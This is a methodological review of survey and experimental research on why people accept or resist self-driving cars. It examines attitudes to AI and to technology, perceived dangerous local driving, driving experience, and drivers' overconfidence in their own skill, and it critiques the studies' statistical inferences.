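Volosin, Kálnay and colleagues (2024), in *The leading role of personality in concerns about autonomous vehicles*, used the same layered approach to predict how eager 328 volunteers, nearly all of them living in Hungary, were to adopt AVs. Age, sex, education and the size of people's home town explained 11.0 per cent of the variance. Adding eight personality measures, including neuroticism and extraversion, raised this to 15.9 per cent, and adding attitudes to technology raised it to 42.5 per cent.

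This result is much stronger than the one from the survey of European drivers. The 26.6 points that technology attitudes added correspond to a correlation of about 0.52 with eagerness. Multiplying that by Schepman and Rodway's 0.58 would give a correlation of about 0.30 between views of AI and views of AVs if attitudes to technology were the only link between them. That is nearly two-thirds of the 0.47 found among the German students.

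Better measurement probably explains part of the difference. Volosin and colleagues used several scales, which measured discomfort and insecurity about technology as well as enthusiasm for it. The negative scale was almost as good a predictor (−0.29) as the positive one (0.30). A scale of optimism alone would not capture the reluctance of someone who agrees that technology improves life but does not want to type a credit card number into a website.

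But some of the result may come from overlap in the questions, because the eagerness scale includes the statement "Computers are capable of the same quality of decision making as human drivers", which is partly an opinion about computers. The researchers recruited volunteers through emails and social media, and warn against generalising from them to Hungary as a whole. The 0.30 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, while the 0.15 from the drivers' survey may well be too low.

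In the Hungarian study, women were 0.45 points less eager than men to adopt a self-driving vehicle, on a five-point scale, when the model held only age, education and home town fixed. The gap fell to 0.14 points once the model included personality and attitudes to technology. In the American data, views of AI accounted for only about a quarter of the gap between women's and men's ratings of AI's driving. The two studies measured different outcomes, but their results hint that attitudes to technology include something that a question about AI's future does not capture.

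### What predicts comfort when nobody is supervising

Kaszas and Roberts (2023), in *Comfort with varying levels of human supervision in self-driving cars*, analysed a European Commission survey of 27,565 randomly selected people in 28 countries, many of whom didn't drive. Interviewers visited them at home in September 2019 and asked how comfortable they would be travelling in a fully automated vehicle with a human operator on board, with an operator supervising remotely, and with no operator.

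The table shows how comfort fell and how its predictors changed. Every row but the first gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of a more comfortable answer in two groups that are alike on the other predictors. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| | Operator on board | Remote operator | No operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totally or fairly comfortable | 70% | 37% | 22% |
| Men compared with women | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
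| Heard of AVs in the past year, compared with not | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Never use the internet, compared with daily users | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Not at all comfortable sharing data with private companies, compared with totally comfortable | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Not at all comfortable sharing data with public authorities, compared with totally comfortable | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

If 20 per cent of a group of women would be comfortable without an operator, the ratio of 1.73 implies that about 30 per cent of similar men would be. With an operator on board, the difference almost disappears. Much of the gap may therefore reflect unease about being alone with the software, or alone in a vehicle at all, rather than about automated driving itself.

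Kaszas and Roberts suggest that internet use reflects people's interest in technology or their capacity to keep up with it. When they ranked the predictors by how much each contributed to accurate predictions, internet use fell from second place with an operator on board to eighth without one, while comfort with sharing data with private companies rose from sixth to first. Interest in technology therefore seems to matter less when there is no operator. However, internet use is a crude proxy for that interest, since people who spend all day online can still think that computers have made life worse.

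Willingness to share data with companies probably reflects trust in those companies as well as concern for privacy. A passenger in an unsupervised vehicle depends on whoever built and runs it, so it makes sense that this trust matters more when there is no operator on board. The opposite pattern for public authorities is harder to explain, but perhaps people think of a vehicle with an operator as being like a city bus.

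Trust in institutions also helped predict young Americans' trust in AVs. Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 1,457 people with an average age of 20.7, most connected with one university, and used machine learning to predict whether each had high or low trust in AVs. The predictions were right 85.8 per cent of the time. Beliefs about AVs' risks and benefits were among the most important predictors, along with trust in institutions such as technology companies, carmakers and government. Personality and many of the technology measures contributed little.

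That is consistent with the Hungarian result. People who like technology may trust AVs because they expect fewer crashes. If so, liking technology would explain little additional variation in trust once a model includes that expectation. The trust score also included agreement that using an AV "would be a good idea", which is nearly the same judgement as weighing its benefits against its risks. Because the model included so many specific beliefs, the weak association between general traits and trust is little evidence of where those beliefs came from.

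People who trust others more may not always be more comfortable with automation. Romanians, Hungarians and Poles made up 10.8 per cent of the European sample but 24 per cent of those who became more comfortable at some point as supervision decreased. Kaszas and Roberts suggest that people in some of these countries trust each other less, in which case a human operator may not reassure them. In Kraus, Scholz and Baumann's model, by contrast, people who trust others less also trust automated driving less. Both could be true, since a suspicious passenger may dislike the software but dislike a stranger at the controls even more.

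### Separating AI from technology

None of these studies tests whether attitude to AI still predicts views of self-driving cars once attitude to technology is taken into account, and published tests of that kind appear to be rare, if they exist at all. Large surveys of acceptance have had other aims. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, used the UTAUT2 model to analyse answers from 18,603 people in 17 countries. Acceptance of Level 3 cars depended mostly on whether people saw them as useful, enjoyable and approved of by others, but this finding does not explain where those impressions come from.

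Kraus, Scholz and Baumann's model comes closest, because it includes both affinity for technology and the propensity to trust automation, and both help predict trust. But the propensity to trust concerns all automation, including automated vehicles themselves, so it is a poor measure of general attitudes toward AI.

An invented example shows what the missing test could find. Suppose that attitude to AI correlates at 0.45 with comfort in a driverless car, and at 0.60 with attitude to technology. The result then depends on how strongly attitude to technology correlates with comfort:

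| Correlation of technology attitude with comfort | Coefficient for AI attitude, both in the model | Coefficient for technology attitude, both in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

In the top row, views of AI matter and views of technology add almost nothing. In the bottom row, views of technology account for nearly all of the apparent effect of views of AI, as the shared-cause explanation predicts. The middle row falls between the correlations of 0.26 among European drivers and about 0.52 in Hungary, so attitude to AI would probably keep a coefficient well above zero.

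In the middle row, the two attitudes together explain about 25 per cent of the variance in comfort. AI attitude alone accounts for five points, technology attitude alone for another five, and the overlap between them for the other 15. The survey data could not be used to determine how to divide those 15 points. A love of technology might make people like AI, or experience with AI might improve their opinion of technology.

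Noise in the measure of technological optimism would complicate the test. If optimism were the only link between attitude to AI and comfort, and its true correlations with them were 0.7 and 0.6, AI and comfort would correlate at 0.42. Controlling for a perfect measure of optimism would reduce the coefficient for AI to zero. Controlling for a measure as noisy as the one in the European drivers' survey, which had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.70, would leave a spurious coefficient of about 0.19. Statistical models that estimate the noise and allow for it would largely solve this problem.

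Overlap between attitudes to AI and to technology in general is a smaller obstacle. Volosin and colleagues had to drop one technology scale because the other predictors accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in a second, very similar scale. But in Schepman and Rodway's study, attitude to AI and technological optimism shared only about a third of their variance. With that much overlap, a survey of 1,000 people could estimate the coefficient for AI to within about 0.07.

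Schepman and Rodway's 2020 study may contain the data for a first attempt, since the same people answered all the necessary questions. But it had only 99 respondents, enough to estimate the coefficient to within about 0.2, which is too imprecise to distinguish the top row of the table from the middle one.

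## Dangerous local driving and how often people drive

People might prefer AI drivers because the human drivers nearby are so bad, even if they don't like AI or new technology in general. Rafe and Das designed their study of Pew's August 2024 survey to test this idea. They borrow terms from migration research, in which bad conditions push people out of one place and good conditions pull them toward another. Most research on the acceptance of self-driving cars deals with the pull of the cars' attractions, but tailgaters and drunk drivers could also push people away from human drivers.

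### Six questions about bad driving

In *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2024), Pew Research Center asked how much of a problem each of six kinds of bad driving was "in your local community". The table shows the answers and the factor loadings that Rafe and Das calculated when they combined the six questions into one measure of perceived danger.

| People driving... | Major problem | Minor problem | Not a problem | Loading |
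|---|---|---|---|---|
| while distracted by their cellphones | 78% | 18% | 3% | 0.75 |
| too fast | 63% | 31% | 6% | 0.79 |
| aggressively (tailgating, weaving, running red lights) | 63% | 30% | 7% | 0.84 |
| under the influence of alcohol | 51% | 41% | 7% | 0.74 |
| in a way that puts cyclists or pedestrians at risk | 47% | 41% | 11% | 0.74 |
| under the influence of marijuana | 37% | 45% | 17% | 0.62 |

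These questions are more closely related to each other than the seven in the AI index are, with an average squared loading of 0.56 compared with 0.44, so the measure itself is sound.

Rafe and Das's measure of dangerous local driving records how people see local driving, which may differ from how dangerous the roads are. In *Many Americans perceive a rise in dangerous driving* (Jackson and Leppert, 2024), 67 per cent of urban residents call speeding a major local problem, compared with 58 per cent of rural residents, although Americans are more likely to die per mile driven on rural roads. The measure also doesn't show whether driving has got worse, despite the word "deterioration" in the title of Rafe and Das's paper. Pew asked about that in a separate question, which Rafe and Das left out, and 49 per cent said that people in their community were driving less safely than five years earlier.

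The outcome compares AI with professional drivers, so it is a poor test of whether dangerous local driving pushes people toward AI. A woman fed up with neighbours texting at the wheel may still think highly of bus drivers, and her neighbours' driving then gives her no reason to rate AI above a professional. A question comparing AI with the average local driver would have been a better test.

### Two small paths in opposite directions

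Rafe and Das fitted two equations. The first predicts AI orientation from perceived danger, driving frequency and control variables. The second predicts the rating of AI's driving, from 1 (worse than a human) to 4 (better), from perceived danger, AI orientation and the same controls. The scores for danger and AI orientation have a standard deviation of about 1.

Imagine two people who are alike on the controls, except that one scores a point higher on perceived danger. The equations predict that this person will

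- score 0.075 lower on AI orientation, which lowers the rating of AI's driving by 0.075 × 0.338, or about 0.025;
- rate AI's driving 0.037 higher than someone with the same AI orientation who sees less danger.

The sum is 0.037 − 0.025, or about 0.012. If 100 people each scored one point higher on perceived danger, the total predicted change would be about the same as one person moving up a single step, such as from "worse" to "not sure".

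This total is not distinguishable from zero, and the estimate is fairly precise. The direct path has a standard error of 0.016, and if the total's standard error is similar, the true figure probably lies between −0.02 and 0.04. So people who see dangerous driving around them are hardly more likely than others to think well of AI drivers.

A total effect near zero can conceal two real, opposing effects. In a textbook example, more intelligent assembly-line workers understand the task better, which reduces their mistakes, but they also get bored, which increases them. A manager who compared only intelligence and mistakes might find no relation and conclude that intelligence doesn't matter. Statisticians call this pattern inconsistent mediation. Rafe and Das believe they have found a case of it, in which bad local driving makes an AI driver more appealing but AI in general less appealing.

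The direct path is the less certain of the two, since its confidence interval (0.006 to 0.068) comes close to zero. Both paths are also much weaker than the link between AI orientation and the rating. Perceived danger has a standardised direct coefficient of 0.031, compared with 0.293 for AI orientation.

### Whether fear of bad drivers spreads to AI

Rafe and Das explain the negative path by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something's risks and benefits by how they feel about it instead of weighing the evidence. People frightened or angered by local drivers would carry that feeling over to AI.

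Experiments provide good evidence that bad feelings can spread in this way. Tversky and Johnson (1981), in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, had people read a graphic newspaper-style account of one person's death and then, in what looked like a separate questionnaire, estimate how many people die of various causes. Their estimates were about 40 per cent higher than a control group's. A story about leukaemia raised estimates for tornadoes as much as for other cancers. In a later experiment, a depressing story that involved no death or danger had almost the same effect, so mood seems to have mattered more than information.

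But those readers had just finished an upsetting story. Pew's respondents had not, and they probably answered the AI questions before the ones about local driving, which Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2024) introduces with the words "Just a few last questions…". If so, the survey's mention of tailgaters can't have made anyone's answers about AI more negative, though a long-standing resentment of tailgaters could have. Given that order, it is just as plausible that people who had spent ten minutes on the dangers of AI judged their neighbours' driving more harshly as a result.

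Another of Rafe and Das's results suggests that any such feeling spreads only so far. When they replaced AI orientation with people's average rating of AI at five tasks other than driving, such as diagnosing illness and approving loans, perceived danger had a coefficient of only −0.015, which could easily be chance. So people who see more danger on the roads like AI slightly less, but they don't rate it as less capable. That is compatible with a spread of feeling, because Schepman and Rodway found that general attitudes to AI were closer to comfort than to judgements of capability. But the spread was much narrower than in Tversky and Johnson's experiments, where it reached every risk they asked about.

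Raue, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2019), in *The Influence of Feelings While Driving Regular Cars*, found a similar two-sided pattern among 1,484 people. Those who had more negative feelings when driving an ordinary car thought self-driving cars were riskier but also more beneficial. The affect heuristic, which predicts that bad feelings make a technology seem riskier and less beneficial, explains only the higher perceived risk. People who find driving unpleasant may see more benefit because they have more to gain from a car that drives for them. These feelings concerned the respondents' own driving, not the behaviour of other drivers.

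A shared cause, such as a general tendency to worry or a habit of choosing the strongest answer, could also produce the negative path. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted respondents to the same Pew survey into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI, six of them about specific worries. The most worried group, 29 per cent of the sample, also rated each of the six driving problems as more serious than any other group did. On a scale from 1 (major problem) to 3 (not a problem), its average rating for phone use was 1.19, compared with 1.45 for the least worried group.

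In this paper, the researchers attribute the connection to a general worldview that shapes which dangers people take seriously. In the other paper, Rafe and Das explain it as fear of bad drivers spreading to AI. The same survey results fit both explanations, but they could also reflect how some people answer surveys. The alarmed group consists mostly of people who answered "extremely concerned" to six questions in a row, and such people may be quick to answer "major problem" too. Two of the seven questions in Rafe and Das's AI index are also about worries. Dropping them would show whether people who see dangerous driving have a lower opinion of AI or are just more inclined to report worry.

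Rafe and colleagues also report that Moderate Skeptics, a group with moderate worries about AI, rated its driving lowest. They conclude that trust in AI matters more than concern about it, but their figures don't support this. Forty-six per cent of Moderate Skeptics distrusted AI with important decisions, compared with 68 and 79 per cent of the two more worried groups, yet those groups rated its driving higher.

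The result may come from a coding error. The four groups' scores average about 2.47 on a scale that is supposed to run from AI driving better to humans driving better. Pew's published percentages would average at least 2.65 on such a scale, wherever "not sure" was placed. They average 2.47 if "better" is coded as 1, "worse" as 2, "about the same" as 3 and "not sure" as 4. If the answers were coded that way, the Moderate Skeptics' high score may mean only that many of them were unsure, as they often were on other questions.

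### Driving frequency

People who drive a lot see more of other people's driving. Jackson and Leppert report that 51 per cent of people who drive at least weekly thought local driving had become less safe, compared with 36 per cent of those who drive a few times a month or less. Weekly drivers were also more likely to call phone use a major problem (80 per cent, compared with 66 per cent). Rafe and Das therefore tested whether perceived danger is more closely related to AI orientation among frequent drivers.

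The study found no evidence that driving frequency affected AI orientation or changed the effect of dangerous local driving. Each step up the six-step frequency scale, from "never" to "daily", went with a change of −0.002 in AI orientation, which was not significant. The interaction between danger and frequency was 0.009, also not significant. The indirect effect of danger, calculated above as −0.025, was −0.030 for people who drive less than average and −0.021 for those who drive more, a difference well within chance.

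Rafe and Das followed a common practice and calculated the −0.021 figure for people one standard deviation above the average driving frequency. That put driving frequency at 6.59, but the scale stops at 6 ("daily"), so the figure doesn't apply to any possible respondent. Their equation gives about −0.023 for daily drivers and −0.038 for people who never drive.

Driving experience may still affect people's views of AI drivers, because how often someone drives is a poor measure of experience. A student who passed the test last spring and commutes every day scores higher than a retired lorry driver who drives only on Sundays. The question doesn't cover years of driving, skill, past crashes or the use of driver assistance.

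How often people drive also depends on where they live and what they earn. *1 in 10 Americans rarely or never drive a car* (Schaeffer, 2024) reports that 18 per cent of urban residents seldom or never drive, compared with 7 per cent of suburban residents. The figure is 19 per cent in lower-income households and 3 per cent in upper-income ones. Many non-drivers may not drive because they live near a subway or cannot afford a car. The model adjusts for income and type of community, but that further reduces the variation in driving frequency, which was already small because 61 per cent of respondents drive daily and another 22 per cent drive a few times a week.

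Even so, the survey rules out a large effect of driving frequency on AI orientation. Given the margin of error, people who never drive and people who drive daily differ by at most about 0.1 standard deviations. This isn't surprising, since there is no obvious reason why driving more often would change what someone thinks of AI.

Driving experience is more likely to affect how people rate AI's driving, because people who drive a lot have firmer ideas of what driving demands. Rafe and Das didn't test this, because they included driving frequency in the equation for AI orientation but not in the equation for the driving rating. In their model, frequency can therefore affect the rating only by changing people's view of AI in general. Anyone with the Pew data could add frequency to the rating equation in a few minutes.

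### Whether the paths are causal

Rafe and Das write of danger "suppressing" enthusiasm for AI, which is a causal claim. They ran many checks on it and acknowledge some of the weaknesses, but the checks are less informative than they look.

Rafe and Das checked how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to eliminate the indirect effect. Technological optimism, for instance, might raise both AI orientation and the rating of AI's driving. If so, the parts of the two scores that the model doesn't explain would be correlated. They report that a correlation of just 0.02 in size would reduce the indirect effect to zero, and they advise caution.

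That figure is probably wrong. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010), which sets out the method, proves that the indirect effect disappears only when this correlation is as large as the correlation that remains between the mediator (here AI orientation) and the outcome after accounting for the other predictors. Judging from the published statistics, that remaining correlation is about 0.29. The threshold depends on how closely AI orientation is tied to the driving rating, not on how small the indirect effect is.

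Optimism could produce a correlation close to 0.29 between views of AI and views of AVs. Judging from the European drivers and the Hungarian volunteers, attitudes to technology could by themselves produce a correlation of 0.15 to 0.30, which would remove between half and all of the indirect effect.

The path from danger to AI orientation is much more fragile. The method assumes that the first variable is as good as random, as in an experiment, but Pew did not randomly assign its respondents to neighbourhoods. Danger and AI orientation correlate at only −0.07, and a slight tendency of anxious people to complain about both could produce a correlation that small. So Rafe and Das are right to urge caution, even if the number they base it on is mistaken.

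They also reversed the model, so that AI orientation influences perceived danger, which then influences the driving rating. The indirect effect fell to −0.003, about an eighth of its original size, and they take this as support for their own ordering. But the reversed effect would be tiny whichever way the influence ran, because it is the product of two small coefficients, roughly −0.07 and 0.037. The original effect is larger because it multiplies a small coefficient (−0.075) by a large one (0.338).

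Methodologists have warned against this kind of argument. *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models* explains why reversing the arrows cannot identify the right model. Cintron and Thoemmes, in *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models' Markov Equivalence Class*, make the related point that several causal stories can fit the data on three variables equally well. To choose between them, researchers need outside knowledge, such as which variable came first or which one an experimenter changed.

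Matching doesn't solve the problem either. Rafe and Das split respondents into those who saw more danger and those who saw less, then paired people with similar characteristics. Among the 4,524 who remained, they found nearly the same indirect effect (−0.022), which they call "quasi-experimental corroboration". But matching can make the two groups alike only in things Pew measured, and the model already adjusted for those.

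A different objection applies to the direct path. If people favor AI drivers because they think local drivers are dangerous, that perception should have little to do with how they rate AI at other jobs. Rafe and Das repeated the analysis for five other tasks. The direct coefficient was 0.041 for driving in this version, but 0.073 for writing news stories. It was −0.029 for parole decisions and not significant for medical diagnosis, hiring and loans. Dangerous local driving doesn't explain an association with support for AI news writing, especially one larger than the association for driving.

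Perhaps people who think poorly of local drivers also think poorly of journalists. That wouldn't explain the parole result, though people who worry about public safety may not want software to release prisoners. These explanations are easy to invent after the fact, so the safest reading is that the direct path reflects some broader outlook and is weak evidence that dangerous local driving itself shifts opinion.

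Rafe and Das nevertheless suggest that improving people's general view of AI, through education and good experiences with it, might do more for ratings of AI's driving than changing conditions on local roads. It is believable that changing road conditions would do little, because the total effect of perceived danger is close to zero. But they treat the 0.338 as the effect of changing someone's mind about AI, when it comes from comparing people whose views already differed.

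### An experiment that would settle it

Rafe and Das propose an experiment in which some people see local crash statistics and others see something neutral. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. A third group would make it more informative, and Tversky and Johnson's work suggests that this group should read a story as upsetting as one about a fatal crash but with no driving in it. Everyone would then answer the questions about AI in general and rate AI's driving against both a professional's and the average local driver's.

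If bad driving pushes people toward AI, only the crash group should rate AI's driving higher, mainly in comparison with the average local driver. If bad feelings spread to views of AI, both upsetting texts should lower opinions of AI in general. If a worried temperament explains the survey results, neither text should change views of AI, even though the crash text makes local roads seem more dangerous. The researchers would have to check that the crash text did make roads seem more dangerous, because a text that alarmed nobody would also leave views of AI unchanged.

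Such an experiment would have to be large. Even if the crash text raised perceived danger by a full standard deviation, which would be a large effect for a few paragraphs, and the survey coefficient of −0.075 were causal, the researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop in AI orientation. Detecting the direct effect on the driving rating, which is even smaller, would take about 15,000 per group.

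Even a clear result would show only that perceived danger changes people's view of AI. To test whether that view in turn changes how they rate AI's driving, researchers would have to randomly assign people to something that changes their view of AI.

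## Drivers' skill, habits and use of driver assistance

Driving frequency had no detectable relation to views of AI in the Pew data. Researchers have also studied how many years people have driven, how far they drive, whether they have crashed, how well they think they drive, how much they enjoy driving and whether they have used driver assistance.

### Years, distance, crashes and enjoyment

Years of driving appear to matter most. Zhang, Yang and Robert (2021), in *Individual Differences and Expectations of Automated Vehicles*, asked 443 US drivers to rate their expectations of a self-driving car's driving, effectiveness and safety from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Ratings averaged 4.94 among people who had driven for 12 years or less, 3.89 among those who had driven for longer than that but no more than 45 years, and 2.79 among those who had driven for more than 45 years. Years of driving accounted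 for 11.9 per cent of the variance in expectations.

But years of driving closely track age, since anyone who has driven for more than 45 years is likely to be over 60. Age alone, split at 55, accounted for 10.6 per cent of the variance. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the two, so the result is poor evidence that long driving experience makes people doubt self-driving cars. To separate them, researchers would have to compare people of the same age who learned to drive at different times, such as 50-year-olds who passed the test at 18 and at 40.

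People who drove almost every day had slightly higher expectations than those who drove less (3.97 against 3.55), but this difference may be due to chance. The published test statistics imply about 1,770 observations, four times the 443 respondents. If the test were based on 443 observations, the result for driving frequency would no longer be statistically significant, but the result for years of driving would still easily be significant.

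Findings on people who drive a lot also conflict. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which frequent drivers preferred to drive without assistance. *Acceptance of Driverless Vehicles* (Nordhoff, de Winter and colleagues, 2018) cites other surveys in which people who drove longer distances were more positive about automated vehicles and would pay more for high levels of automation. Both results are plausible, because someone who drives 40,000 kilometres a year could free up many hours with a car that drives itself but is also used to driving without one.

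Nordhoff and colleagues' own survey suggests that such characteristics matter little. They paid 7,755 people in 116 countries €0.20 each to answer questions about driverless shuttles that carry passengers to and from a station. Acceptance correlated below 0.20 with every personal characteristic they examined, including travel habits. Respondents were unusually keen, with an average score of 4.90 out of 6 for agreement that they would enjoy a ride, which may have weakened the correlations.

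There is less evidence on crashes. In Kaufman and colleagues' survey of young adults, those with low trust in AVs averaged 0.35 collisions over the past three years, and those with high trust averaged 0.34. The respondents were about 21 on average, so many had had little time to be in a collision. The count also includes collisions that were someone else's fault, and these might make a person think worse of other drivers rather than of themselves.

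Tennant and colleagues found that European drivers who enjoy driving view AVs less favourably. But in Pew's 2017 poll, cited in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), only 9 per cent of those unwilling to ride in one named the enjoyment of driving as a reason, while 42 per cent named a lack of trust and 30 per cent named safety. Keen drivers may prefer to give safety as their reason. Another possible explanation is that Pew asked about riding, and someone who loves driving can still want a robotaxi home after drinking at the pub.

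### Comparing the car with oneself

People can judge a self-driving car against how well they think they drive, whatever their view of AI. In The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Jean-François Bonnefon imagines a rational buyer who hears that a car is 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The buyer would be safer in the car if they were an average driver, but less safe if they were a much better one.

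Suppose a self-driving car is safer than 60 per cent of drivers, and a driver called Marta believes she is safer than 80 per cent. Suppose also that the median driver has 4.0 crashes per million miles, a driver safer than 60 per cent has 3.5, and a driver safer than 80 per cent has 2.6. Marta would expect switching to the car to raise her crash rate from 2.6 to 3.5, an increase of about a third. If she is actually a median driver, switching would cut her rate from 4.0 to 3.5, a reduction of an eighth.

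Marta can therefore refuse the car without disliking AI. If she drives as well as she thinks, she is right to refuse it on safety grounds. But her skill matters only if she would otherwise drive herself. If she would otherwise take a taxi with a driver of median skill, the self-driving car is safer. She should also want most other people to switch, since the car drives better than they do.

Many people rate themselves about as highly as Marta does. In a survey of 896 Americans by Shariff and colleagues, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of US drivers. At most half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many respondents must be wrong. But most drivers can be safer than the mean. If two drivers in ten cause all the crashes, the other eight have fewer than the mean number. This makes Shariff and colleagues' larger survey, of 1,745 Americans, harder to interpret.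 Its median respondent thought 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them, which could be true of many careful drivers.

Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked US drivers how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads. Most wanted it to be safer than they believed their own driving to be.

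Marta's reasoning explains the answer about buying, but not the one about public roads. A car that drives better than most people would make the roads safer for her even if she drives better than it does. So people may be treating their own driving as the standard any machine should meet, rather than working out their own risk.

### Why equal safety may not be enough

Shariff and colleagues offer two explanations for such high demands. One is that people overrate their own driving, and the other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a human. Liu, Wang and Vincent argued in 2020 that equal safety is "far from enough" for self-driving vehicles.

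To separate the two, Shariff and colleagues asked a random half of each sample how safe an AV would need to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same about a human taxi driver. People with an inflated opinion of themselves should demand more safety from both, while people averse to algorithms should demand more only from the AV. In the survey of 1,745 people, only 11 per cent would ride in an AV that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver.

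People who rated their own driving more highly did demand more, but in the survey that used percentiles, self-ratings mattered much less for AVs than for human drivers. Compared with respondents who rated themselves lower, those who placed themselves above the 75th percentile had about 0.54 times the odds of accepting an AV at that level and about 0.20 times the odds of accepting a human driver. If half of the people with lower self-ratings would accept each ride, about 35 per cent of those with higher self-ratings would accept it from an AV and 17 per cent from a human.

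The larger survey found no clear difference of this kind, and both surveys have weaknesses. Respondents rated themselves and stated their demands on nearly identical sliders, so a habit of choosing high numbers could explain part of the link between the two. The percentile survey also asked how safe a car would need to be before people bought one, but the sentence it had them complete was about riding in one.

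Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Shariff and colleagues told half of 1,925 Mechanical Turk participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. Those who read this placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the rest. They also demanded less of human drivers, by about eight percentile points judging from the published statistics. Their demands on AVs were only about two points lower, which could easily be chance.

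Overconfidence therefore seems to explain less of the resistance to AVs than the surveys suggested. Shariff and colleagues conclude that self-ratings may not have a tight causal effect on the safety people demand. Some people may want an AV to be perfect, regardless of their own skill. The slider in the percentile survey ended at "Only if it were 100% safe", which would suit both perfectionists and people who never want to ride.

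On average, people in the experiment wanted an AV to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68 per cent. Doubts about how well the software drives shouldn't produce this gap, because the question specified the level of safety. If respondents accepted that premise, something else about being driven by a machine bothered them. Their general attitudes toward AI are an obvious candidate, but Shariff and colleagues didn't measure them.

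In the percentile survey, however, 19 of the 449 respondents asked about an AV would ride in one that was among the least safe 1 per cent of drivers, compared with only one of the 447 asked about a human driver. Some of the 19 may have misread the question, but Shariff and colleagues suggest that they were enthusiasts who would enjoy riding in an AV whatever its safety record.

People also weigh things other than safety when they choose a car. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Perceptions and Attitudes Towards Automated Vehicles, United States, 2021* reports a survey of 3,382 people from a randomly recruited panel. Respondents chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier, and the level they would feel safest with. The two were the same for 73 per cent, but about 21 per cent preferred to own a higher level than the one they felt safest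 with, perhaps because they wanted to rest or work while travelling.

### More automation for other people

If people think they drive better than others, they should see more need for automation in other people's cars than in their own. In *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others*, Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found that respondents did prefer lower levels of automation for themselves than for others, both in a nationally representative sample of 580 Americans and in another sample of 193.

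Climateer Investing's *A Major Roadblock for Autonomous Cars* (2024) reposts a Harvard Business School article reporting that about 77 per cent of participants rated themselves better than automated vehicles. The article also reports that 60 per cent thought other people were worse, which could mean worse than the vehicles or worse than the participants.

General attitudes toward AI can't easily explain why people want something different for themselves than for others, because someone who dislikes AI should want less of it in every car. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether people think the technology would work less well for them than for others. In an experiment with 803 people, participants' higher ratings of themselves explained the difference in preferences, but different ratings of the vehicles did not.

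This is stronger evidence than Shariff and colleagues' experiment that people compare automated driving with their own, but the two results are compatible. People's ratings of their own driving skill may affect how much automation they want in their own car, where the alternative is driving themselves, more than whether they would ride in a robotaxi. Shariff and colleagues' experiment was about a ride-hailing service, where the passenger's driving skill is irrelevant.

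General beliefs about machines can affect how well people expect a self-driving car to drive compared with a human. Lab Manager's *Believing Machines Can Out-Do People May Fuel Acceptance of Self-Driving Cars* describes a survey that linked acceptance of the cars to a belief that machines can outperform humans. Someone who believes this may expect a car to drive better than even a very good driver. The same survey found lower acceptance among people who thought the cars were dangerous or creepy.

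### Driving habits and young adults' trust

Kaufman and colleagues compared driving habits with beliefs about AVs as predictors of trust. They gave respondents 43 statements about driving style, covering habits such as honking at others and daydreaming at the wheel. They also asked about anxious thoughts while driving, driving frequency, collisions, and the risks and benefits of AVs.

The table compares respondents with high and low trust. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. It is positive when the high-trust group scored higher.

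| Measure | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|
| Overall balance of AVs' benefits over their risks | 1.66 |
| Belief that AVs can reduce crashes | 1.12 |
| Concern about giving up control to an AV | −0.74 |
| Has ridden in an AV | 0.49 |
| Sees ordinary driving as risky | −0.26 |
| Has used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead | 0.25 |
| Feels in control when driving | 0.11 |
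| Driving frequency | 0.04 |
| Collisions in the past three years | −0.02 |

At a *d* of 1.66, the average high-trust person scores higher than about 95 per cent of low-trust people. The figure is about 60 per cent at a *d* of 0.25 and 52 per cent, or almost no difference, at 0.04.

The predictive models gave similar results. A model using only beliefs about risks and benefits was almost as accurate as one using all 130 measures (84.6 per cent against 85.8). Without those beliefs, accuracy fell to 73.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even then, no measure of driving style or anxious thoughts while driving was among the top 20 predictors.

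The trust score overlaps with the risk and benefit beliefs, but the table compares each measure separately, so this overlap can't explain why driving habits differed so little between the two groups. Among these young adults, how people drive seems to have little to do with whether they trust a self-driving car.

Nearly everyone in the sample was under 25, so the study can't show what effect decades of driving experience might have. The result for frequency is hard to interpret, because Kaufman and colleagues describe a seven-point scale but report averages of about 44. They also didn't ask respondents to rank themselves against other drivers, so the study doesn't test Marta's kind of reasoning.

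Young people who considered ordinary driving risky trusted AVs slightly less, which is some evidence against the idea that the dangers of human driving push people toward automation. Similarly, Raue and colleagues found that people with bad feelings about driving see more risk in self-driving cars, though they also see more benefit.

### Learning from driver assistance

Driver assistance gives people direct experience of software that steers and brakes, so it should be more relevant to AVs than years of driving. In Kaufman and colleagues' survey, people who trusted AVs more had used every kind of assistance listed in the results more often, but the differences were small, from about 0.14 standard deviations for automatic emergency braking to 0.30 for stability control.

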